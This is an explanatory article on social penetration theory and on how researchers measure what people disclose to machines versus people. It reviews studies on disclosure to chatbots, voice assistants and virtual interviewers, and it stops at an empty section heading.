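# Social penetration theory and what people disclose to machines

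## What is social penetration theory?

Social penetration theory is an account of how two people become close. The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor developed it during the 1960s, and *Social penetration* (Altman and Taylor, 1973) gave it the form that textbooks teach. They claimed that two people grow closer as they reveal themselves to each other, starting with facts that anyone may know and gradually moving to things that almost nobody knows. "Penetration" refers to entering another person's personality, and the theory covers friendship as much as romance.

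The process depends mainly on self-disclosure, which means telling another party something personal about oneself. Researchers now commonly describe disclosure by its amount, depth, intent and honesty, but Altman and Taylor worked mostly with breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of topics a person discloses about, and depth is how intimate the information is. In their early papers, "breadth" meant the amount of exchange, which is different from the range of topics because someone can talk for an hour about football and disclose on only one topic.

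Altman and Taylor pictured personality as an onion. In the textbook chapter *Social Penetration Theory*, the outer skin holds public facts such as age, home town and taste in music. The layers beneath hold attitudes, such as those on religion or politics, that a person shows only to some people. The core holds values, self-image, unresolved conflicts and deep fears. The layers get harder for a listener to penetrate towards the middle. People guard the core because a listener can use what is there against them and, once in, can easily come back, so telling a secret reduces their future privacy as well as embarrassing them at the time.

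The onion also has segments, one for each area of life, such as work, family, love and money. Breadth is how many segments two people talk about, and depth is how close to the core they get. A summer romance may reach the core in one segment and leave the others untouched, while neighbours may chat about everything and confide nothing. Even people who are getting to know each other mostly stay near the surface. *Social Penetration Theory* reports that when the communication researcher Arthur VanLear analysed conversations in developing relationships, 65 percent of the talk dealt with public matters, 19 percent with semi-private ones and 2 percent with intimate ones. The remaining 14 percent revealed nothing about the speaker.

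To do experiments on depth, Altman and Taylor needed to measure how personal a fact is. Taylor and Altman (1966), in *Intimacy-Scaled Stimuli for Use in Studies of Interpersonal Relationships*, collected 671 statements on thirteen topics and had sailors and college freshmen rate each for intimacy on an 11-point scale. Among the sailors, "How I like my coffee" scored 1.3, "My political opinions" 4.8, "What I am most afraid of" 8.4, and the things in life a man was most ashamed of 9.9. The students' ratings agreed closely with the sailors' overall (a correlation of 0.90), but the sailors considered feelings about killing during a war fairly private (6.6), while the students considered them hardly private at all (2.9). So the layers are not in quite the same order for everyone. Taylor and Altman also thought "intimacy" was too broad a concept and wanted to break it into parts.

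### Sailors and roommates

The early research took place at the US Navy's Naval Medical Research Institute. In 1962 the Navy set up Project ARGUS there to study how isolation affects small crews in submarines, undersea habitats and similar settings. Altman worked there with William Haythorn, and in 1965 they published a study of what men in isolation tell each other.

*Project ARGUS*, a November 1967 Navy article by Haythorn, describes an experiment with eighteen pairs of men, some with similar and some with differing scores on dogmatism and on the needs for achievement, affiliation and dominance. Nine pairs spent ten days in a 12-by-12-foot room, doing scheduled tasks, with almost no contact with the outside world. The other nine did the same tasks on the same schedule in identical rooms, but they could leave between tasks, ate in the regular mess and slept in barracks. The isolated pairs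 exchanged more varied and more intimate personal information. Haythorn wrote that men in isolated groups sometimes get to know each other "too well too soon".

This supports one part of the theory and complicates another. Isolation clearly increased the breadth and depth of disclosure among men who had not chosen each other's company. But two of the nine isolated pairs could not finish the ten days, two more became markedly hostile, and in one case the experimenters stepped in to prevent a fight. None of the control pairs had such trouble, so among these men, more disclosure went along with more friction. The sample was small, and the 1965 result presumably rests on the men's own reports of their conversations, since by August 1967 the team had still not analysed its records of the men's free conversation. *Self-disclosure in isolated groups*, a later study by Taylor, Wheeler and Altman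 of Navy recruits under different degrees of isolation, replicated the earlier findings. It also found that men who were generally inclined to reveal themselves disclosed more to their partners.

Taylor meanwhile followed college roommates, who are also put together but are free to go out. Haythorn (1967) reported in *Project ARGUS 1967*, a five-year review of the programme, that students who described themselves as inclined to open up exchanged more with their roommates, in both breadth and depth. In a follow-up, 300 naval recruits took a battery of personality tests and reported how much they disclosed to various people. Personality mattered somewhat, but the situation and the relationship seemed to matter too, so the group turned to experiments in which they could vary the situation.

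### Forecast, outcome, next step

For the motive behind disclosure Altman and Taylor went to social exchange theory, in which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had treated relationships as a matter of returns and expenses. The basic quantity is simple:

Outcome = rewards − costs

The rewards of a disclosure include sympathy, advice, liking and the other person's confidence in return. The costs include ridicule, gossip, a quarrel and the loss of privacy. Before disclosing something, a person makes a rough forecast of the outcome and speaks if it looks good enough. The speaker then compares the listener's reaction with the forecast. If the reaction is as good as expected, or better, the speaker forecasts a better outcome for the next, slightly more personal disclosure and goes deeper. After a lukewarm reaction, the speaker tends to stay at the same level. After a bad one, the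 speaker returns to safer subjects. Early reactions matter a great deal because the speaker has so little else to go on. If one of the first two encounters is unpleasant, the relationship may never form, whereas one unpleasant encounter in ten is only a nuisance.

The theory does not require these calculations to be accurate. Altman and Taylor doubted that people have reliable information about each other, and they focused on the outcome as the speaker perceives it.

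Social penetration theory uses two standards from Thibaut and Kelley to define what counts as a good enough outcome. The first is the comparison level, which is the outcome a person has come to expect from relationships of that kind. Someone who has had few close friends expects little and is easily pleased. The second is the comparison level of alternatives, which is the best outcome currently available elsewhere. A relationship is satisfying when its outcome is above the comparison level, and stable when its outcome is above the best alternative. A relationship can therefore be stable but unsatisfying. For example, a lonely person may keep confiding in a dull and unsympathetic acquaintance because there is no one else.

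Haythorn's review describes the first attempts to test the mechanism. The experimenters varied the rewards and costs of an interaction, confirmed or upset people's expectations about later interactions, and compared situations ranging from a "stranger on the train" to relationships that people could not leave. Early results suggested that an experimenter could influence the process. Taylor, Altman and Sorrentino (1969) continued this work in *Interpersonal exchange as a function of rewards and costs and situational factors*.

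The communication theorist Julia Wood objects that the cost-benefit picture, with its focus on one's own gains, cannot deal with compassion, fairness or care. The psychologist Paul Wright points out that close friends treat each other's good fortune as a reward in itself. Wright's point is easier to accommodate, since the calculation can include a friend's happiness as a reward. But if it includes everything a person might care about, it no longer predicts very much.

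In social penetration theory, reciprocity means answering a disclosure with one of similar intimacy. Altman and Taylor expected it most in the early stages of a relationship, but they did not settle why it happens. The listener may see the speaker as more trustworthy, come to find openness attractive, or feel indebted.

Altman and Taylor divided the development of a relationship into four stages, which EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Social penetration theory* lists as orientation, exploratory affective exchange, affective exchange and stable exchange. In the orientation stage, people make small talk and stay polite. In the exploratory affective stage, they offer opinions on moderately personal subjects and show some feelings. Casual friendships are at this stage, and many never go further. In the affective stage, people discuss private matters, develop nicknames and private jokes, and feel secure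 enough to criticise each other. By the stable stage, they know each other well enough to predict how the other will feel about most things. Relationships develop quickly at first and slow down as the layers become harder to penetrate, and most stall well before the last stage.

Relationships can also go into reverse, which Altman and Taylor called depenetration and compared to a film run backwards. They argued that when the costs come to exceed the rewards, people close off the deepest subjects first and keep talking about superficial ones long afterwards. This is doubtful, at least in marriage. Tolstedt and Stokes found in 1984 that as couples grew less intimate, the range of their topics shrank, as predicted, but the depth of what they disclosed increased, probably because unhappy couples talk about their grievances, which are intimate.

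### Two new colleagues

Suppose Ines and Rob join the same firm on the same Monday. The sailors' ratings from 1966 give a rough idea of how deep each exchange goes.

Ines and Rob are in the orientation stage. At the coffee machine, Ines mentions how she takes her coffee (1.3) and Rob tells her about his hobbies (2.0). Neither has anything to lose. Both expect a few minutes of polite talk and get slightly more, because Rob is funny and Ines laughs, so each now thinks the next conversation will go well.

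In the second week Rob admits how angry he gets when people hurry him (5.3), at the risk that Ines will repeat it to their manager. She responds by telling him what kinds of orders she resents (5.7). Her disclosure almost exactly matches his in intimacy, and the exchange goes better for him than he forecast. Over the next few weeks their talk spreads to films, parents and politics, growing in breadth faster than in depth.

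In the second month the manager harshly criticises one of Ines's reports in front of the team. At lunch she tells Rob how it feels when someone criticises her like that (7.0), and she expects sympathy. If Rob describes a time he was criticised that still bothers him, she gets sympathy and a confidence in return, and next time she may tell him what she worries about most (7.6). If he is kind but says nothing about himself, she has revealed more than he has, and she will probably stay at this level until he confides something similar. If he jokes about it at the next team meeting, the outcome is far worse than she forecast. She will still talk to him, but only about hobbies and weekends, and it will take many pleasant lunches before she confides in him again.

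Pace matters too. If Rob had confessed the thing in his life he is most ashamed of (9.9) on that first Monday, Ines would probably have backed away. EBSCO's *Self-disclosure* notes that confidences too intimate for an acquaintance can bring withdrawal or rejection. Ten years on, the risk is disclosing too little. If Rob then refuses to tell her about a problem because it is personal, she may well feel slighted.

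### Openness that comes and goes

Ines might also confide in Rob one week and keep to herself the next, with nothing wrong between them. The main objection to the 1973 account from research on human relationships is that openness between friends and couples rises and falls in this way. The onion model only allows for movement inwards as people grow closer and outwards as they break up, so it can't describe a good friend who wants to be left alone for a while.

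Altman came to agree, and in 1981 he published a revision with Anne Vinsel and Barbara Brown. They called it dialectical because it gives equal weight to two opposed needs. *Social Penetration Theory* describes these as the needs for contact and separateness, with the tension between them producing cycles of disclosure and withdrawal. On this view, periods of withdrawal are an ordinary part of a close relationship.

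Some of the evidence came from dormitories at the University of Utah. Altman and his colleagues asked freshmen how they sought out and avoided other people, photographed the walls above their beds, and checked two years later who was still enrolled. Students who stayed had tended to keep their doors open, invite visitors and put up decorations that reflected several sides of their lives. They had also been more likely to arrange the furniture to create some private space, and to sometimes go elsewhere to be alone. Those who left had often put up only one kind of picture, such as all ballet or all skiing, and played music too loud to talk over. The pattern fits the revision better than the onion model, because the students who stayed managed both contact and retreat. However, students leave university for many reasons, and wall decorations are an indirect measure of openness.

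The 1981 revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. In the 1973 account, a drop in disclosure meant that a relationship was stalling or breaking down. In the revised account, the drop may instead be the low point of a cycle, and researchers can distinguish the two only with a record that covers several cycles.

The communication theorist Sandra Petronio, whose own theory of privacy builds partly on Altman's later work, raises a more basic objection. She argues that people may reveal private things to express themselves, release tension or control someone, without wanting or gaining a closer bond. If she is right, disclosure is weak evidence of a relationship, which is directly relevant when the listener is not a person.

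### When the listener is a machine

Altman and Taylor had in mind two people, each with layers of personality to reveal. But in 1966, Taylor and Altman suggested that an experimenter could automate one side of the exchange. A participant could choose statements from the researchers' list and receive a prearranged reply of known intimacy, picked by a confederate or "even a computer search procedure". They meant this as a way to control an experiment on human exchange. The procedure is much like a simple chatbot, but it leaves open how people would behave if they knew nobody was at the other end.

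Under the computers-are-social-actors view, people apply social habits to machines much as they do to people, so they should disclose to a machine as they would to a person. Reciprocity may be one of these habits. If Ines answers Rob's disclosure with one of her own without thinking about it, she may do the same with a program, although the program has no past to be ashamed of and risks nothing by "confiding". On this view, disclosure to a machine should also start shallow and deepen with acquaintance.

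If disclosure has the same rewards but lower costs, people should disclose more and reach intimate subjects sooner. A program lowers the costs because it will not smirk or mention the subject in a team meeting, and its user does not have to face it at lunch the next day. People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have kept from their families, because they do not expect to meet the stranger again. Such talk needs no relationship and need not lead to one, so by the same reasoning, disclosure to a machine could be intimate from the first conversation without deepening over time.

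But the rewards may fall too, and then people should disclose less. At that lunch, much of what Ines wants is Rob's good opinion, his own story in return, and an ally in the office next week. Sympathy from a program may be worth little to someone who believes that nothing in it cares, and confiding is hardly worth even a small risk if it wins no friend. The 1973 theory doesn't determine whether the risks or the rewards fall further. That depends on what the speaker believes about the machine and who else is available to listen, so the balance could easily differ between a person with close friends and a person with none.

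## How are amount, depth, intent and honesty measured?

To test whether people tell machines more than they tell each other, researchers first have to define "more". Altman and Taylor described disclosure by its breadth and depth, which don't cover whether it is true or whether the speaker meant to make it. In 1976, the communication researchers Lawrence Wheeless and Janis Grotz published questionnaire scales that added both, and Wheeless developed them further in 1978. The scales divide disclosure into amount, depth, honesty, intent and valence (Lee, Park and colleagues, *Better Data from AI Users*, 2023).

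Amount is how much a person discloses, which researchers count in words, statements or time. Depth is how intimate the information is. Intent is how consciously and deliberately the person discloses it. Honesty is how accurately the disclosure represents the person. Lies reduce it, and so do sincere mistakes, such as when an impatient man calls himself patient because he believes he is. Valence is whether the information is favourable or unfavourable to the person.

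Amount, depth, intent and honesty can vary independently. A man who spends twenty minutes telling a chatbot about his new kitchen discloses a lot, but nothing deep. If he then types that he has never loved his wife, he discloses something very intimate in a few words, unless he is drafting a line for his novel. And if he dictates a message about the kitchen while his wife is crying in the next room, the recording may reveal something he did not intend to tell anyone.

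In an experiment with 25 Korean children aged 11 to 14, Lee and colleagues found that the amount and depth of disclosure diverged. They put a home-made smart speaker with an animal's face in each child's home and had it play scripted lines. Some lines were about the device ("Bunny" felt cold and wanted a blanket), some were about the child, and some combined the two. The researchers counted the characters in each child's transcribed replies, and asked the children how much and how deeply they felt they had expressed themselves. Both kinds of line drew more disclosure, but the effect of combining them went in different directions on different measures, so character counts alone would have given the wrong idea about the other results. The team did not measure intent or honesty.

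Other researchers blend the dimensions into one number. *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers* (2026), a brain-imaging study, has items that would suit three of Wheeless's scales:

- amount: "I revealed a large amount of personal information during the conversation"
- depth: "The information I disclosed was highly intimate and deep"
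- honesty: "I was completely honest and authentic in what I shared"

Participants rated these and a fourth item, about expressing their true and deep core feelings, from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the four ratings and called the result depth. Someone who told long, intimate lies and admitted it (7, 7, 1 and 1) would score 4, the same as someone who answered 4 to every item.

### Questionnaires

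The psychologist Sidney Jourard, who began the systematic study of self-disclosure in the 1950s, simply asked people what they had told to whom. Hou, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Excessive Use of Microblogs an Internet Addiction?*, describe the 60-item version of his questionnaire, which they gave to Chinese college students. It has ten items on each of six subjects: attitudes and opinions, tastes and interests, work or study, money, personality, and the body. For each item the respondent picks a code:

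- 0: has told the other person nothing about it
- 1: has talked about it in general terms
- 2: has talked about it in full detail, so that the other person could describe the respondent accurately
- X: has lied or misrepresented it, so that the other person has a false picture

The X, which marks a topic the student has lied about, is a rare attempt to record honesty, but it counts as 0 in the scoring. So a student who has lied to her mother about money gets the same score on that item as a student who has never mentioned money to his. The total for each listener, which can run from 0 to 120, also mixes breadth with depth. A score of 60 could mean general talk about all sixty items or full detail about thirty of them.

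Jourard had people answer separately for a mother, a father, a friend and so on, because he knew that disclosure depends on the listener. He still considered openness a fairly stable trait, and Kreiner and Levi-Belz (2019), in *Self-Disclosure Here and Now*, object that such questionnaires miss what changes from one conversation to the next. Even the size of the desk and of the room can affect how much people disclose. Missing these changes is a serious weakness for research on machines, where the interesting differences are often between two versions of the same conversation.

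People also misjudge how much they disclose. *A Rating Scale of Intimate Disclosure between Late Adolescents and Their Friends*, a study of 128 students at Williams College, concludes that self-ratings of intimate disclosure are higher than objective ratings. *Effects of self- and partner's online disclosure on relationship intimacy and satisfaction* (2019) found some agreement between participants' ratings of their own openness online and other people's ratings of their Facebook pages. The correlation was 0.51, so the self-ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the outside ratings. The comparison covers just 48 pages, because fewer than half of the participants gave access to theirs.

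The two findings are compatible. If everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, open people still score higher than reserved ones, and a comparison between two groups is still valid. The comparison is not valid if people exaggerate more about one listener than another. Someone who likes to think of herself as close to her friends, and is slightly embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot, could easily overstate how much she tells her friends and understate how much she tells the chatbot.

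### Counting and coding

Researchers who have a transcript don't have to rely on the speaker's memory. The simplest measure is a word count, which psychologists have used since the early days of the field, along with the time people spend talking about themselves. *Alter egos alter engagement*, a 2025 chatbot study, measures the quantity of disclosure by the number of words people typed in answer to nine questions. Words are quick to count and leave little room for dispute, but long-winded people score higher. *Getting acquainted*, a 2022 study of children and robots, instead counts the different statements a child made about himself or herself, which leaves out repetition and chatter. This method requires someone to judge what is a statement and what is about the child. In that study, two annotators marked the answers and settled their disagreements by discussion.

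Software can also count kinds of words, such as "I" or words for emotions. The most common program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, produces an "authenticity" score, which measures how open and unguarded the style is. This is easy to mistake for a measure of honesty, but a skilled liar could presumably get a high score.

Researchers usually need people to read the text and judge its depth. In 2007, Azy Barak and Orit Gluck-Ofri drew up a widely used set of criteria for judging messages in online forums. Kreiner and Levi-Belz report agreement of 0.71 to 0.77 between the judges, and cite it as a sign that high agreement is hard to get, even with training.

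People can disagree about whether something is a disclosure at all. Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, showed 37 people extracts from conversations with a voice assistant. Experts had already picked out all 176 extracts as potential disclosures. For 87 of them, at least 85 percent of the raters said that the speaker was disclosing or possibly disclosing something. For 40, fewer than two-thirds did. Raters agreed more about intimate disclosures (a correlation of 0.42), so human coders probably overlook shallow disclosures more often than deep ones. The more intimate extracts also tended to be more negative in emotional tone (−0.33), so depth and valence, though distinct, are not completely independent in practice.

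Language models now do some of this reading. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more than 300,000 messages from a four-week trial of ChatGPT, too many to code by hand. They turned Barak and Gluck-Ofri's criteria into instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave every message three scores. The table paraphrases their rubric and its examples.

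| | 1: no disclosure | 2: some disclosure | 3: high disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | General facts only (how long one needs to travel round India) | Ordinary facts about the writer, such as age, job, family or interests (being 25 and working in a bakery) | Appearance, personal experiences or problem behaviour, of the writer or someone close (years of insomnia and several medications) |
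| Thoughts | General opinions (feeding wild birds can harm them) | Thoughts about the writer's own past or plans (hoping to go to medical school) | Intimate thoughts about the writer's character or health (self-hatred after lashing out at a friend) |
| Feelings | None (buying groceries and cleaning a room) | Mild confusion or everyday frustration (failing to find a parking spot) | Intense emotion, such as humiliation, anxiety or fear (terror of failing an exam) |

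If a message fits several levels in one category, the model must choose the highest. One confession in a page of small talk therefore gets the same score as a page of confessions, which keeps depth separate from amount. The rubric also treats information about people close to the writer as the writer's own disclosure. A message about a sister's drinking can score 3 for information even if the writer reveals nothing else.

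A model can apply the same instructions to every message without fatigue, but it may also repeat the same mistake. When human coders misread sarcasm, they do so inconsistently, so their errors partly cancel out. If a model reads "I'm dying of embarrassment" as deep distress, it will do so throughout, and any group that writes that way will seem to confide more.

### One message, four dimensions

Suppose that Ines, the new colleague who confided in Rob, pastes an email to her manager into a chatbot and types a request above it:

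> Please make this email sound more professional. Hi Martin, sorry the figures were late. I've just started on sertraline and I'm still not sleeping. You'll have the rest on Thursday. Ines

Sertraline is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. The message is 31 words long, but only ten are about her health. A coder who counts statements would find one about the medication, one about sleep, and perhaps a third in the admission that her figures were late. The amount is small by any of these measures.

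The depth is considerable. On the rubric from Fang and colleagues, the sentence about sertraline scores 3 for information because it is almost the same as the rubric's example of insomnia and medications. The scores for thoughts and feelings are less clear. One coder might give 1 for each, because Ines offers no reflections and "sorry" is a conventional phrase. Another might give 2 for each, counting the promise for Thursday as a plan and the apology as mild regret. The average of the three scores is then 1.7 or 2.3, depending on the coder.

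Intent is harder to measure because the same words can reflect different intentions. Ines means to tell Martin about the sertraline, but she may not think of herself as telling the chatbot anything. She may see the chatbot as a tool for fixing sentences, like a spellchecker, or she may have left the detail in on purpose so that it would suggest a suitably careful tone. A second message might help. If she writes "actually, take out the part about the medication", she has at least noticed the detail, although she may be worried only about Martin reading it.

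The message may not be true. Ines might be inventing a medical excuse, or sending a colleague's email under her own name to see what the chatbot does. She might be taking sertraline but sleeping well. A prescription record could show whether she has the drug, but not how she sleeps or why the figures were late. A coder can't tell from the 31 words which of these cases is true, and so has to treat the message as honest when scoring its depth.

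Late work and sleeplessness have negative valence because they reflect badly on Ines, though the explanation may make the lateness look better. If coders count her email as a disclosure to a machine and the same words said to Rob over lunch as a disclosure to a person, they are comparing two different acts.

### Labels and wizards

To compare machines with people fairly, experimenters need to separate what a partner does from what the participant believes it to be. They often do this by varying the partner label, which is what they tell the participant about the partner, whether or not it is true. Suppose everyone in a study chats with the same program, but the experimenter tells half of them it is a person. If that half discloses less, the label caused the difference, because nothing else varied. If a study instead compares a real counsellor with a real chatbot, both truthfully labelled,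 researchers cannot tell whether people responded to the label or to the counsellor's better questions.

When a study finds no difference between partners labeled human and those labeled machine, participants may not care which they are talking to, or they may not have believed the label. Even a clear difference shows only the effect of believing the label. A chatbot that is unusually good at getting people to disclose would have the same advantage under both labels, so the comparison would not detect it.

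In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human plays the part of the machine. This let researchers study conversations that the software of the day could not hold. Ferland and colleagues used this method between February 2019 and May 2020. Their 33 participants spoke to "Joanna", a small circuit board connected to a speaker and presented as a prototype scheduling assistant. A researcher in another room played its lines from a soundboard of stock phrases. Joanna asked what was on the participant's schedule and how stressful it would be, and later how it had gone. It never gave an opinion or revealed anything about itself. Even so, the team found 256 likely disclosures, and 28 of the 33 participants made at least one.

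Participants may have sensed the human behind the speaker. When the researchers revealed the deception, 11 participants said they had never suspected anything. Those 11 had made an average of 9.45 disclosures each. Ferland and colleagues compare this with 9.14 for the full sample, but 9.14 is the average for the 28 people who disclosed something. The average across all 33 is about 7.8. It is reassuring that the participants without suspicions did not disclose less, although 11 people are too few to show much more than that.

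Lee and colleagues also criticise the method because it does not show whether a design would work in a machine that has to run by itself. Many of the classic findings on disclosure to machines come from studies that used hidden humans or fixed scripts, so they are stronger evidence about how people treat something they take to be a machine than about any particular chatbot.

### Comparing results across studies

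One experimenter counts words and another uses a seven-point scale, so their raw results are not comparable. Researchers get round this by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of scores within the groups. Hedges' g, named after the statistician Larry Hedges, is a common version:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups, and s is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. J corrects for small samples and is roughly 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. Without J, the result is Cohen's d, which tends to be slightly too high in small studies.

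Suppose 20 people who think they are talking to a machine type 120 words on average, and 20 who think they are talking to a person type 100, with a standard deviation of 40 in each group. The difference is half a standard deviation, and multiplying it by the small-sample correction J, which is 0.98 here, gives a g of 0.49. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If word counts followed a bell curve, the average person in the machine group would write more than about 69 percent of the people in the other group. But with 40 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 1.12, so the experiment could not rule out that thinking they are talking to a machine has no effect on how much people type.

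An effect size also depends on what the researchers are comparing. For their 11 unsuspecting participants, Ferland and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.92, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.62, but the comparison is with zero disclosures. Because a count cannot fall below zero, the figure shows that these people disclosed things to Joanna, but not whether they would have told a human assistant more. Pooling can also mislead, because once every result is expressed as g, a reviewer can average a study of word counts with a study of intimacy ratings and get a number that measures neither amount nor depth.

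### What people would say, remember saying, and say

Some studies measure willingness to disclose by asking people what they would tell a given listener. One older questionnaire describes twenty social situations and asks how much the respondent would reveal in each. In the terms of social penetration theory, such answers capture the speaker's forecast before any listener has confirmed or contradicted it. They help show what attracts people or puts them off. But answering carries no risk, and people may report that they would disclose more or less than they actually would to a listener.

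*Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* (2026) is a step further removed from real conversation. Participants read about a fictitious legal case and wrote what they would add if they went on describing it to an AI assistant. Coders set aside the facts a lawyer would need and scored the rest, giving 1.0 for each non-essential personal detail and up to 2.0 for highly sensitive information. Separating what the task requires from what people volunteer is a good idea, and it would help with Ines's email, since the chatbot hardly needs the name of her drug to correct her tone. The weights are more questionable, because three harmless details score 3.0 and one highly sensitive fact scores at most 2.0, so amount can outweigh depth. The case was also invented, so participants risked no secrets of their own.

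Reported disclosure is what people remember telling someone. It can cover years of friendship or months of private chatbot use that no researcher could record, but it is subject to the same errors of memory and self-image as Jourard's questionnaire. Observed disclosure is what people actually said or typed. It is the best evidence for amount and depth, but participants have agreed to let researchers read their conversations and may hold back for that reason. A transcript also doesn't show what a person considered saying but left out.

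None of the three measures honesty well. Asking people whether they were honest works only if they answer honestly, and Fang and colleagues point out that self-report measures in general rest on the same assumption. *Using Observational Dyadic Methods in Youth Mentoring Research* argues for observing conversations instead of relying on questionnaires, because observation captures disclosure as it happens. But a convincing liar can seem as open to an observer as an honest person does. Checking what people say against the facts is better but laborious. To measure actual disclosure, Lind (1970), in *A Study of the Self-Disclosure and Self-Presentation Variables*, obtained true personal information about 27 male students through depth interviews, then had the people the students said they confided in rate it. This is rarely feasible with thousands of chatbot users, so researchers often compare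 how many embarrassing things people admit to different listeners and assume that more admissions mean more honesty.

The evidence of intent is in the speaker's mind and may not last long. Kreiner and Levi-Belz give the example of someone who says "I'm a relief teacher". This is a deliberate disclosure about the speaker's job if the listener is a stranger, but it only explains why Thursday is difficult if the listener is a colleague who already knows the job and is trying to arrange a meeting. To tell the difference, a coder needs the surrounding conversation and sometimes needs to know what the listener already knew. Listeners may also learn more than the speaker meant to tell them. When one of Joanna's users said that anger about a test had led to a bigger snack than planned, a rater took it as a sign of disordered eating. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they meant to reveal,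 but the question draws attention to the disclosure. Ines might say that she meant to tell the chatbot about the sertraline, even though she hadn't thought about it until someone asked.

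## Do people disclose more to machines than to people?

On average, people do not disclose more to machines than to people. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments that compared how people treat a machine and a person in the same role. For self-disclosure, they found a Hedges' g of 0.025 (95 percent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21), where a positive number means more disclosure to the machine. In an experiment where word counts had a standard deviation of 40, this would mean one more word to the machine, with an interval from about six words fewer to eight words more.

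A result near zero can also come from having too little data. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. Theirs was 0.089, so the results were about eleven times as likely if there is no average difference as if there is one. They count this as strong evidence for no difference. A Bayes factor depends partly on how large researchers assume any difference would be, but the main findings held when Zhou and colleagues changed that assumption.

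The review covered 23 kinds of response, and in several of them people clearly treated machines worse. They were less generous and helpful towards machines (g = −0.65), thought them less competent (−0.46) and liked them less (−0.35). But they took risks on a machine about as readily as on a person (−0.02), and told it about as much. This is slightly awkward for social penetration theory, which implies that people should tell less to a partner they like less, unless telling it is also less risky. However, the averages come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

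### What the average covers

The disclosure figure is based on 21 effects from nine studies. Zhou and colleagues define self-disclosure to include both amount and depth, so a difference in one could cancel out an opposite difference in the other.

The average also comes from studies of older machines. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. They describe their results as a benchmark from before generative AI. Most of the machines in the review followed rules or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once.

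To make the comparison fair, they accepted only experiments in which the machine did the same job as the person equally well, although its voice and appearance could differ. This rules out many practical reasons for confiding in a chatbot, such as its availability at three in the morning or its patience with repeated complaints, because a matched human partner in a laboratory is just as available and patient. The average therefore shows whether people disclose more to a partner because it is a machine, but not whether someone with a chatbot on their phone tells it more than they tell their friends.

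The most serious limit is that opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose people tell machines more about shameful subjects (g = 0.3) and less about everyday ones (g = −0.3). A review with equal numbers of both kinds of study would find no average difference, even though the type of listener affected disclosure in every study.

A moderator analysis tests whether an effect changes with the topic, the kind of machine or some other feature of the studies. Zhou and colleagues ran one only where the results varied significantly and at least ten studies were available. They didn't run one for disclosure, which had nine studies and no significant variation (p = 0.109). But a test on nine studies easily misses real variation, and they estimate that about 45 percent of the variation in the disclosure results reflected true differences between studies.

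Another result in the same review shows how much a study's method can matter. On average, people rated machines slightly lower than humans on rapport, empathy and similar qualities (−0.16), but the difference was not significant. People who only imagined the interaction from a written description rated machines much lower than humans (−0.71), while people who took part in a live one rated them about the same (0.08). Nobody has been able to split the disclosure studies this way, so the individual experiments are still worth examining.

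### A stranger in the next room

An experiment at the University of Southern California (USC) seems to contradict the average. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reported on interviews conducted by "Ellie", an animated woman on a screen who was part of SimSensei, a system for detecting signs of depression and other mental health problems. Ellie listened, nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered sympathy in stock phrases. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant was from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful subjects to lift the participant's mood. Some questions were much harder, such as those about something the participant felt guilty about or an event they wished they could erase from memory (Abrams, 2014, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*).

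Before the interview, the experimenters told one group that Ellie was a computer program that used artificial intelligence to choose its replies. They told the other group that Ellie was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in another room who would watch and listen to them on a screen and choose its replies from a set of recordings. In each group, some people got a fully automatic Ellie and others got one with a human operator, regardless of what they had been told. This separated the effect of what people believed from the effect of whether a human actually operated Ellie.

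Participants who thought Ellie was automatic reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a human was in control (an average total of 16.5, against 18.6). They also scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human actually was in control made no significant difference to either score. The effects of this belief are modest. Gratch and colleagues give a Cohen's d of 0.75 for the difference in fear, but the test statistic they report implies only about 0.4.

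Neither questionnaire measures disclosure, since someone can feel relaxed and say little, and the team acknowledged that it had no objective measure. Abrams describes further results from the same study, which Lucas led. In the videos, people who believed that only a computer was present showed more intense sadness on their faces. Abrams also writes that they were more honest about their symptoms, but gives no figures. Visible sadness is better evidence than a questionnaire because people rarely plan their expressions, but it still doesn't show what they revealed.

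The team recruited 239 adults through Craigslist but analysed 154. They excluded people who didn't believe what the experimenters had told them, sessions in which the hidden operator found out which group the participant was in, and nine sessions in which the software failed. Excluding disbelievers makes sense in a study of belief, but people who accept that a program can hold a spoken conversation may differ from people who accept that a stranger is working a puppet, so the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

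All the participants in the study talked to Ellie, and the two groups differed in whether they thought a stranger was watching. One participant who thought so complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment is good evidence that an unseen observer makes people more guarded. Abrams presents it as evidence that patients would rather open up to virtual humans than to real ones, but the participants were not patients, and none of them talked to a human interviewer face to face. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would rather talk to a program than to a kind doctor whom they can see and who can do something about their problem.

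An earlier result suggests that people may disclose more to an artificial face even when they think a person is listening. Kang and Gratch (2014) describe an experiment from 2010 in which people talked about themselves more to on-screen characters presented as avatars than to real people over a computer link. An avatar represents a human user, so the participants presumably thought that a person was listening in both cases.

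### A person in the room

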